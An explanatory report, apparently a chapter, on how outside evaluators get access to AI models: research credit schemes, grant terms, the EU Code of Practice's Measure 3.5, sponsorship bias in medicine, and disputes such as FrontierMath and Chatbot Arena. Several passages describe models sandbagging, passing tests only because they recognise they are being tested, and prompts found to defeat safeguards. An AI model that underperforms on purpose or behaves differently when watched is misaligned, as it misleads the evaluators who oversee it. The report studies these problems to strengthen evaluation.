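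Any large amount of free use that Artificial Analysis or Arena receives would therefore have to come from private agreements. The developers' published programmes do not state an amount for either company or the terms of its access. Readers of a commercial ranking cannot tell from these programmes whether its publisher paid the public price. The publisher would need to disclose any free tokens, early access and fees separately, because each creates a different kind of dependence.

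The offers open to any customer are a poor substitute. Meta's $20 credit is too small for a company that tests every new model. Mistral's free plan and OpenAI's data-sharing scheme could expose a private test to the developer whose models it ranks.

### Why developers screen applicants

Developers have practical reasons to choose recipients themselves. OpenAI checks applicants and their institutions to prevent fraud, which is a risk when credits have a cash value. Anthropic cites the number of applications as its reason for covering a narrow range of topics and not replying to unsuccessful applicants. Neither company can give API access to researchers in countries where it does not offer the service. Screening also helps with safety, since a researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous instructions can look much like an attacker.

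These reasons justify checking who applicants are and whether their work fits the programme, but they are a weaker justification for choosing between proposals without explanation. Harrington and Vermeulen, who conducted most of their interviews in March and April 2024, called developers the gatekeepers of access. They worried that companies could favour research that matched company priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. They accepted that companies could legitimately ask about an applicant's background and plans, but pointed out that doing so also let companies pass over valid requests.

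Harrington and Vermeulen's evidence is stronger on priorities than on commercial threat. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testing of GPT-4 before release was biased towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and later recruited more widely. The developer Inflection invited specialists in biological engineering because it considered that field high-risk. Both examples concern testing by invited experts rather than credits for released models. On credits, Harrington and Vermeulen noted that OpenAI and Cohere published lists of preferred topics, which might influence what researchers propose.

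Their discussion of gatekeeping includes no case of a developer rejecting an application because the findings might embarrass it. Such a rejection would be hard to detect when the developer gives no reasons. A developer could make bias easier to spot by publishing the number of applications and awards by topic, country and type of institution.

Harrington and Vermeulen also repeated Longpre and colleagues' complaint that programmes favour people with connections, which in OpenAI's case meant knowing its employees. Anthropic has a written rule that favours insiders by letting its employees request exemptions from the usage policy for close collaborators, while ordinary recipients of credits get none.

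### Who misses out

Country and affiliation rules exclude some researchers before anyone reads their proposals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept applicants only from countries where they offer the relevant service, and NAIRR serves researchers in the United States. An independent researcher cannot apply to Google's academic programme and would struggle to qualify for OpenAI's.

The same grant buys less testing in some languages than in others. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for the same useful output. If a question takes twice as many tokens in one language as in another, $1,000 buys half as many runs. Developers also tend to price in dollars, so a fall in the local currency raises the cost for anyone who has to pay after the credits run out.

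Credits reach some African evaluators. Three of the twelve projects that Adan and colleagues examined (Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench) used OpenAI credits. Continuity was the larger problem. IrokoBench, which tests models in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources, including OpenAI, Google, Oracle and Cohere's research arm. AfroBench, which covers 64 languages, used credits from Google and OpenAI. Its team made a smaller version so that others could run it more cheaply.

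None of the access programmes behind the twelve projects renewed automatically, so a team that wants to test each new model must keep applying, with no guarantee of another grant. A researcher whose second application fails may be unable to check whether a fault found in one model persists in the next. Adan and colleagues recommend renewable access that lasts several years, much longer than OpenAI's 12-month limit.

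Even government institutes can take part in an evaluation without running the models. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its platform and supplied the scoring rules. Automated scores differed most from human reviewers' scores in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but there is no record that Kenya could rerun the tests to investigate.

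National income does not fully explain this division of work. Adan and colleagues also found no record of Canada, a high-income country, running models in any of the network's three published exercises. They relied on public documents, which cannot show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. Direct credits would have let Kenya's institute run its own tasks, but it would also have needed staff and a say in how to score the results.

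### Who could choose instead

Harrington and Vermeulen proposed that independent reviewers at public bodies, such as the NSF or the AI safety institutes, could allocate developers' credits. A public agency has no product to protect and can publish its criteria. It can also combine credits from several companies, so that researchers can compare models without applying for each one separately. But as NAIRR shows, an agency can only distribute what companies give, on the conditions they attach, and a national scheme may exclude researchers in other countries.

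An independent intermediary, such as a university or a foundation, could accept applicants from several countries and keep their research plans away from the developer, but its own preferences can replace one barrier with another. The Data Sciences Institute at the University of Toronto, for example, distributes Claude credits to research teams. Its *Claude API Credit Award* requires each lead researcher to have won or applied for an outside grant as lead applicant in the past three years. That rule favours established academics, whereas OpenAI's programme encourages early-stage researchers to apply.

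None of the programmes described here advertises a lottery among qualified applicants, which would remove most of the scope for favouritism. Someone would check applicants' identity and eligibility and whether each proposal was a genuine evaluation, and a random draw among those who passed would decide who received the credits. Researchers could also compare the winners with similar applicants who missed out. The initial check would still need care, because a developer that controlled it could exclude unwelcome projects, and applicants might submit several entries for one project.

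The case for a lottery is strongest when grants are small. Suppose two reviewers each spend half an hour on every application, at $50 an hour, and one in ten applicants succeeds. Reviewing then costs $500 for each $1,000 grant. A five-minute eligibility check followed by a draw would cost about $42. A shorter form would also help applicants. If it took half an hour instead of four hours, a one-in-forty chance of winning would be enough to justify the effort, valuing their time at the same $50 an hour. For a $50,000 grant, the full review would cost only 1% of the award, so choosing carefully between proposals would be easier to justify.

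## Setting the terms: model versions, account protection and the right to publish

The terms of a grant determine what evaluators can learn with its credits. A thousand dollars buys the same number of tokens whether the recipient can test an unguarded version of a model or only the public one, but evaluators learn different things from each version. Poor terms also tend to bias results in a particular direction, which readers who know the terms can often identify.

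### How each term affects the results

Developers often keep several versions of the same model. The public version has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and filters may also block some requests and replies. A helpful-only version lacks the refusal training. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure to the public version, which refuses 80 and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. The score of 15% shows roughly what an ordinary user would get, but it is a poor guide to the model's full ability, because someone who got round the refusals might get many more correct answers. An evaluator could measure that ability by putting all 100 questions to the helpful-only version. That score would overstate what the public can easily obtain, so a study of dangerous abilities needs both versions.

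A grant may also cover only a smaller or older model, or cap how long the model can reason before it answers. The evaluator will then underestimate what the best version can do.

Depth of access matters too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes two levels beyond black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its logits (the scores it gives each possible next token) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). White-box access covers the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), design, training data and development records.

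Reasoning models also write out their working, known as a chain of thought, which developers may hide or summarise. An evaluator who cannot read it may record a pass when the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

Developers update models, sometimes without changing the name, and retire old ones. Suppose an evaluator sends 5,000 neutral loan applications on Monday and 5,000 emotional ones on Friday, and the developer updates the model on Wednesday. Any difference in the model's responses to the two sets could come from the update. Sending the applications in random order would spread the effect of the update across both sets, and using a fixed, dated version would avoid it. Retirement is harder to work around, because nobody can repeat the study on a retired model. A good grant would keep the tested version available for some time after publication.

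Rate limits can distort results as well as slow the work. The 40-step agent run described earlier sends 1.64 million tokens in all. If an account can send only 30,000 tokens a minute, and the developer counts re-read text towards the cap, one run takes at least 55 minutes and 100 runs take almost four days. An evaluator in a hurry may drop the longest tasks, which are often the hardest, and the model will look better than it is. The model can also look worse than it is. If the developer's system rejects 5% of requests for exceeding the limit, and a carelessly written scoring script marks each one as a wrong answer, a model with a true score of 80% will appear to score 76%.

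Evaluators often start with mild prompts and move on to severe ones, so providers are most likely to suspend their accounts just as the tests reach the most harmful behaviour. The published results will then have few or no runs in the most serious categories, where gaps matter most. A researcher who fears suspension may leave those categories out from the start, and readers will not know that anything is missing.

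If a developer trains on an evaluator's questions, the next model's score will rise whether or not its ability has improved. One sign of this is a higher score on the old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. For example, if a model scores 60% on the old set and its successor scores 85% on that set but only 65% on a fresh one, about 20 points of the gain probably come from exposure to the test. An evaluator can check for this only by keeping some questions back and never sending them to the developer's API.

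Limits on publication can distort the body of research even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose 20 teams test a model and ten find a serious fault. If the developer blocks five of those ten papers, only five of the 15 published studies will report a fault, or a third instead of a half. Delay is less harmful than a veto, but if the developer replaces the model before a finding is published, it can dismiss the result as out of date.

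### Account suspensions and the 2024 safe-harbour proposal

The fear of suspension became a public issue in 2024, after Midjourney closed researchers' accounts. That year, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would protect researchers from suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a company can stop a study by closing an account. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could at least offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

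The main change since then is that the EU's Code of Practice now includes a promise not to retaliate. The voluntary credit schemes have changed less. OpenAI and Anthropic do not exempt ordinary recipients of research credits from their usage policies. A researcher who uses the credits as intended, for example by asking a model to write malware to see whether it will refuse, may therefore be breaking the rules.

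The designers of a scheme could easily remove much of this risk. The grant letter could list the kinds of forbidden prompt that the project needs and name an employee who can restore a blocked account. The developer would also have to mark the account as a research account, because automated abuse detection systems don't check grant letters.

### Measure 3.5 clause by clause

The fullest written terms are in Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice. The chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, which its chairs assumed when drafting would be about five to 15 companies. It covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that arise from a model's advanced abilities. All signatories must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks;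 and harmful manipulation. A company may identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. If it has not identified discrimination as a systemic risk, a researcher studying bias in hiring has no clear claim to access under the Measure.

Companies that sign the Code must give "adequate free access" after release to an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", and Measure 3.5 sets no minimum number of evaluators, runs or tokens. The appendix on the full risk assessment before release calls for enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and treats 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations, but Measure 3.5 does not extend those standards to testing after release. The gap matters because $1,000 would pay for 24 runs of a test like AutoformBench, which used more than 3,000. Readers are meant to interpret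 the Code's terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that reading, 24 runs would be adequate only if they could reveal something useful about the risk.

Access must cover the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question. A company could not satisfy the Measure by offering its cheapest model. The most capable version may differ from risk to risk, for instance if one is better at finding software faults and another at persuasion. The clause does not cover models that a company uses only internally, however capable they are.

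**Chains of thought.** Evaluators must also get the chains of thought of that version, "if available". The text does not settle whether this includes chains of thought that a company hides from customers. "Available" more plausibly means that the model produces them, since elsewhere the Measure suggests that companies monitor hidden chains of thought because third parties cannot see them.

The third kind of access is to the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk, such as a helpful-only model. A company without such a version does not have to build one. The number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security rules may differ for each kind of access, so a company could let 50 academics test the public version through an API and allow only three vetted teams to use the one with the fewest safeguards on its premises. The Measure also allows companies to provide access through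 hardware they supply or by letting anyone download the model.

Companies must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications. This would address the complaint that developers choose evaluators without explanation, though the companies still write the criteria and make the decisions. No signatory is known to have published such criteria, although a full check of every company's site might find some. The nearest equivalent is the eligibility rules for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google credit schemes. The OpenAI and Anthropic schemes include only public models, so their rules do not cover how to qualify for a helpful-only version.

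**No training on test data.** Companies may store and analyse evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the inputs or outputs without express permission. The rule for outside evaluations before release is stricter, since companies need permission even to store or analyse the data. After release, a company could read an evaluator's prompts and add a filter that blocks those prompts and little else. Repeating the test would then show a large improvement, even though reworded versions of the same requests would still work. Evaluators can guard against this by saving a set of unused rewordings for the second test.

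Companies promise to take no legal or technical action against evaluators because of their testing or what they publish. Technical action presumably covers suspending accounts and reducing rate limits. The promise applies only if evaluators follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. They must also not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse users' data, use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety, or use findings to threaten anyone.

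The public-safety condition could be awkward for someone testing whether a model gives useful advice on weapons, since a test that elicits such advice produces dangerous text. The evaluator would benefit from agreeing in advance on how to store and destroy it. The promise also appears to cover only evaluators the company has given access, so it would probably not help uninvited testers, such as the researchers who lost their Midjourney accounts.

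The European clause requires the disclosure procedure to bar the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. Cohere's rule of four weeks' notice involves a shorter wait, but the European clause is valuable mainly because it ends the company's control on a known date. An evaluator who sends the company a draft as soon as the findings are firm can use most of the six weeks for writing and peer review.

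A company need not give access to a "similarly safe" model, meaning one that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or one whose risks were found acceptable in a full risk assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The exemption applies to each risk separately.

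A new flagship model would rarely qualify, because it would normally outscore its predecessors. Smaller and cheaper models often could, even if far more people use them. The company itself decides whether a model qualifies and justifies the decision in a confidential report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If a model qualifies on every risk, the company does not have to publish a summary of that report, so a rejected applicant may be unable to check the company's reason.

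Measure 3.5 contains nothing on rate limits or on keeping a tested version available. An evaluator negotiating access under it would have to argue that both are part of "adequate" access.

### What companies objected to

Industry groups opposed compulsory outside assessment throughout the drafting of the EU's AI code. In response to the second draft, CCIA Europe (2024), which represents technology companies, complained that EU lawmakers had already rejected mandatory third-party assessment when negotiating the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported similar complaints about the third draft. CCIA called the external assessments burdensome, and DOT Europe, another lobby group, objected that the Act did not require them before or after release.

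Microsoft went into more detail in two papers that its German subsidiary sent to the country's economics ministry. They are dated February and April 2025 in Germany's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft said the normal practice was to admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules. It also wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny, such as bug bounties, which pay people who report faults.

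In April, Microsoft argued in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that external assessment should be optional. It pointed out that a recital of the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that few experts could assess systemic risks, and that nobody had established reliable criteria for judging their work. It proposed that the Code encourage external assessment before release only when a model posed new risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. It also wanted less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access.

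Microsoft's legal point is reasonable, but it has limited force against a voluntary code, since a company that prefers internal testing can refuse to sign and show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The shortage of assessors was a practical problem, and the final text allows for it by letting a company that searches early and finds nobody suitable skip external evaluation before release, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The proposed test of expertise is harder to defend. Most large developers would consider their own staff expert enough, yet outsiders are useful partly because they notice what those staff miss.

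The final Code kept free access after release but dropped the phrase "non-restrictive". It kept computing budgets and engineering support in the appendix on full risk assessments, but not in Measure 3.5.

### Enforcement and evaluators' qualifications

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply with the AI Act by other appropriate methods, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The institute is a campaign group that works on large-scale risks from technology.

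The Commission can therefore enforce Measure 3.5 only indirectly, by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for breaching the Act. A signatory that gave evaluators no access would weaken its claim to have complied with the Act, but it could try to prove compliance some other way. Measure 3.5 also gives a rejected evaluator no right of appeal, and the Act's formal right of complaint belongs to companies that build products on a model.

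The European Commission has much stronger powers when it tests a model itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it can demand access, which may extend to the weights and everything the developer's own employees can use. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to an introduction to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They cover Commission staff and the experts it appoints, so an academic with credits gains nothing directly, but the rules offer a useful standard for comparison.

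| Term | OpenAI and Anthropic research credits | Measure 3.5 | The Commission's own evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer, using published criteria | The Commission |
| Model versions | Public ones | The most capable public one and the one with the fewest safeguards | The Commission specifies them |
| Depth | The same as for other API customers | Chains of thought, if available | Up to the weights and employee-level access |
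| Speed | Ordinary account limits | Not mentioned | The Commission can set a minimum |
| Developer's use of test data | Depends on the scheme | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk, with no training unless the evaluator agrees | The Commission can order the developer to stop logging |

Measure 3.5 leaves open the possibility that a developer that can watch a test in progress will adjust the model or its filters before the test ends. The power to stop logging addresses this problem.

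The AI Office has also started work on who should count as a qualified outside evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop planned for 15 July. The workshop was to cover the independence and qualifications evaluators should have when developers engage them under the Code. Applicants needed a record of high-quality evaluations or of influential work on AI governance. Common standards could make it harder for a company to reject a critic as unqualified, but they could also shut out newcomers if they required long experience or security arrangements that only large organisations can afford.

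Two days after the planned workshop date, the AI Office met the Code's signatories to discuss monitoring after release, among other subjects. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the meeting covered how evidence from real-world use could supplement testing before release. The summary does not mention evaluators' access.

Outside bodies have paid more attention to the rules for testing before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which covers eight developers, quotes the Code's appendices on such testing as its European reference point. A similar comparison for Measure 3.5 would be simple to produce. It could record whether each signatory has published criteria, how many evaluators it has admitted and which versions they have tested.

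### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Black-box access lets an evaluator prove that a fault exists, because one harmful reply can be enough, but it provides much weaker evidence of safety. If an evaluator sees no failures in n independent runs, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. For the 543 agent runs that $1,000 buys at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price, that limit is about 0.55%. A service handling a million similar requests a day could still fail about 5,500 times a day. The calculation also assumes that users' requests resemble the test prompts, whereas an attacker will look for prompts that nobody has tested.

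*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues, among other things, that auditors with white-box access can mount stronger attacks. They can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the model's reply, and use this to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. Black-box auditors have to rely much more on trial and error, so their failure to find a weakness is weaker evidence that none exists.

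White-box auditors can also train the model further on a few examples. This may bring out abilities that the safeguards had hidden, and it shows what someone could do with a stolen copy. They can also examine activations for signs that the model processes tests differently from ordinary use. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents and training data, which they called "outside-the-box" access. An auditor could then check, for example, whether the training data included the test questions.

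Shallow access limited what METR could conclude from its evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model) and that it had too little information to interpret some results well. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. That may be slightly too strong, since an evaluator can sometimes spot odd patterns in the answers alone, such as a model failing easy questions while solving hard ones. But a model that underperformed consistently would leave few such clues.

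Uuk also wanted the Commission to have an explicit right to test models with and without their safeguards. The final regulation does not mention those versions, though its provision for employee-level access could cover them.

Deeper access lets researchers study a model's activations, but they are still learning to interpret them, and a pattern that looks like awareness of a test may have another explanation. Many studies do not need this access. A researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English needs the product that patients use and people who can judge the answers. The case for deeper access is strongest when the evaluator wants to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or would not deceive its users.

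The main objection to deeper access is security. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere, Hurel and colleagues identified seven kinds of risk from outside evaluation, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Google, a developer with an interest in the answer, helped to pay for the analysis. The researchers still consider outside evaluation essential, and describe a deadlock in which developers restrict access because the risks are poorly understood, and evaluators lack the information they need.

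Hurel and colleagues propose matching the safeguards to the kind of access. Their framework maps six kinds of access, from sending queries to inspecting training data and internals, against the seven risks. They propose technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles are familiar from computer security: give people only the access they need, share as little data as possible and end the access on a fixed date. An evaluator who needs only chains of thought would not have to meet the same requirements as one who works with the weights.

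Evaluators can also study a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed a research API with more functions than the commercial one, through which researchers could inspect parts of the model or train it further while the weights stayed on the developer's computers. This reduces the risk of theft but does not remove it, because detailed outputs can still help a competitor imitate the model.

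That possibility is also the core of the trade-secret objection. A rival could train its own model on another company's chains of thought, and details of a model's design may be commercially valuable. Narrow confidentiality agreements can deal with much of this. Before a model's release, the Code requires outside evaluators who need access to commercially confidential information to protect it. An agreement could name the protected items, such as the architecture and the raw chains of thought, and state that test results and descriptions of harmful behaviour are not among them. A clause covering "all information obtained during the evaluation" would protect the same secrets but also let the developer block publication of the findings.

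Working on the developer's premises offers the best protection for weights, but it limits who can take part. API credits are as useful in Nairobi as in San Francisco, apart from differences in language and rate limits. An evaluator who has to spend a month at a company's office also needs travel money, a visa and an employer who can spare them, which credits don't provide.

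## How payment and free access can bias an evaluator

An evaluator with good written terms can still produce findings that favour whoever supplied the money or access. The supplier's interest often influences decisions that an honest researcher could make either way, such as which of two reasonable tests to run, but it rarely leads to false numbers. Drawing on research into forensic experts, Kalkar and colleagues warn that such biases can unintentionally affect what evaluators notice and which evidence they pursue.

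### How a benefit reaches the findings

Free access can influence which questions an evaluator studies. A team with free credits could study either whether a model refuses to write malware or whether it gives poorer customers worse financial advice. If the developer's scheme favours the malware study, the team has a reason to choose it. The resulting paper may be accurate, so the bias is visible only across many papers, as a shortage of work on subjects the developer would rather avoid.

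Payment or free access can bias an evaluator's choice of test or comparison. An evaluator can compare a new model with the developer's previous one, which it will probably beat, or with a rival's, which it may not. The effort put into a test matters as much as its design. An evaluator who makes ten attempts to get round a model's safeguards is far less likely to succeed than one who makes 100, but both could truthfully report that they tried.

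Payment and free access can bias how an evaluator words the abstract, which is the only part many readers see. If a model gives dangerous instructions in three of 200 attempts, the evaluator can call it safe in 98.5% of cases or report three successful attacks.

A publication veto can hide unfavourable results, but researchers can also delay or withhold them without one. They may spend an extra three months checking a damaging result, or put it aside for a project that is easier to publish.

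Fear of losing the next grant can influence all of these choices even if the developer says nothing. Suppose an evaluator believes that a critical paper would cut the chance of renewal from 80% to 60%. The expected loss is $200 on a $1,000 grant and $400,000 on a $2 million contract. This belief affects the evaluator's behaviour even if it is wrong.

### A fee, a credit and access that money cannot buy

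A $1,000 credit usually creates the weakest dependence, because anyone with another $1,000 can replace it.

Fees create a stronger dependence, especially when much of the evaluator's income comes from one client. A testing firm with ten equal clients loses a tenth of its revenue if one leaves, while a firm with a single client loses all of it. Clients can also look for a more lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

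Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, a helpful-only version or its internal safety records, and no one can buy them on the open market. For an evaluator that specialises in this material, this probably creates the strongest dependence of the three, because neither donations nor savings can replace the access if the developer withdraws it. An evaluator with independent funding would at least survive the loss, but a contractor that relies on one developer for both fees and access has the most to lose.

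| Benefit | What the evaluator risks losing | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in credits | Tokens it could buy at the public price | Does the paper disclose the credits? Did the team run the same tests on models from companies that gave it nothing? Are the most severe categories missing? |
| A fee | Income, and perhaps the business | Who chose the questions? How much of the firm's income comes from this client? Has the firm ever published an unfavourable report on a paying client? |
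| Access that is not for sale | The ability to do this kind of work | Could the developer veto or redact the report? What did it refuse to show? Do the conclusions rest on evidence that readers cannot see? |

### What medicine has measured

Medicine has the best measurements of sponsorship bias. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trial reports declare their funding, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to pool. Researchers can therefore measure how industry funding affects results, as they would measure the effect of a drug.

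The main evidence review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), produced for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covered 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of the other studies reported that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 76% of the sponsored ones did.

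The evidence on harms is weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms. In the 2017 update, the ratio for favourable harms results was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be either more or less likely to report favourable results on harms.

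Standard checks of trial quality did not explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most checks and better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. An AI evaluation with clean code and a large sample could likewise favour the developer through its choice of comparison. The Cochrane review also found evidence of bias in wording, since results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a study of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks, looked for the same mismatch, with favourable conclusions accompanying unfavourable results.

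None of this proves that the money caused the favourable results. Companies may choose to pay for trials of treatments they already expect to work, and those trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved were impartial.

Food research shows a similar pattern. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer funded the work than when industry contributed nothing. Industry alone funded 16 of the 35 intervention studies, which included human trials. None of those 16 reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, all seven unfavourable results would fall among the other 19 by chance less than 1% of the time. But the studies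 did not all ask the same question, so part of the difference may come from what the manufacturers chose to study.

The degree of company involvement seems to matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding (odds ratio 2.9). Favourable results were about equally common whether or not the researchers had made their statistical analysis plan available (89% and 88%), so a public plan may not remove the bias.

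The most useful comparison for judging research done with API credits would be between trials that received money and trials that received only a free drug or device. The Cochrane review's main figures do not separate the two. *The effectiveness of extra corporeal shock wave therapy for plantar heel pain* includes a small example. One trial declared a free supply of equipment and found no significant benefit, while two trials had some form of manufacturer sponsorship that their papers did not make explicit, and both found that the treatment worked. Three trials are too few to show that free supply is harmless.

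Medical sponsors also control far more of the research than a company that gives away credits. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor in only one of these trials. The study classed another 12 trials separately because industry had funded them but seemed not to have run them. A typical credit recipient writes the script, saves the replies and does the scoring, so their work is closer to those 12 trials. The medical figures are therefore a better guide to paid evaluation than to a $1,000 grant, and even for paid evaluation they suggest the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

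### Meta's 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, Meta (then Facebook) invited outside academics to work on a large study of how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes. The project tested whether outsiders can work independently with data that only a company holds. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. The academics registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text, while Meta's employees handled the raw data. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

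The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the arrangement as a model. Meta had influenced the agenda, and the academics relied on its staff to explain how the systems worked and what data existed, so they could not ask for datasets they didn't know about.

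One of the experiments shows why such knowledge matters. For three months, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one, and found no significant effect on political polarisation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. The comparison group had therefore not used the ordinary feed throughout. Meta had an obvious reason to make the changes during a disputed election, so they do not show that it was trying to influence the study. But a company that controls the product can alter one side of a comparison during an experiment, even if the academics have full control of the paper.

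Wagner usefully judged the quality of the work separately from the independence of the arrangement. But this is one observer's judgement of one project, and there was no comparison group of academics who had the same data without Meta's involvement. API users are better placed in that they can collect their own data from the model, but they still depend on the developer to tell them when the model or its filters have changed.

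### FrontierMath and late disclosure

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known this.

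Epoch's associate director at the time, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch also said it was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. But even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust how long a model reasons before it answers.

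Critics suspected that the access had inflated o3's score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, much lower than the earlier 25%. The difference does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, the earlier test may have used much more computation, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

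The case shows that a funder can delay disclosure by contract, and that people who contribute to a test may not know who will benefit from it. It does not show that Epoch softened its results for OpenAI. Epoch published a score less than half as high as OpenAI's, which is some evidence that it did not. But it published that score after the controversy, when it had a strong reason to demonstrate its independence.

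### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over a public ranking involved selective testing rather than payment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena, the user-voted ranking then called Chatbot Arena, let a few developers privately test many versions of a model before launch and then make only the best performer public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

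The advantage comes partly from luck. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. A rival that submits one version gets no such advantage. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for about 30%. This data can help developers tune their models to what Arena's voters like.

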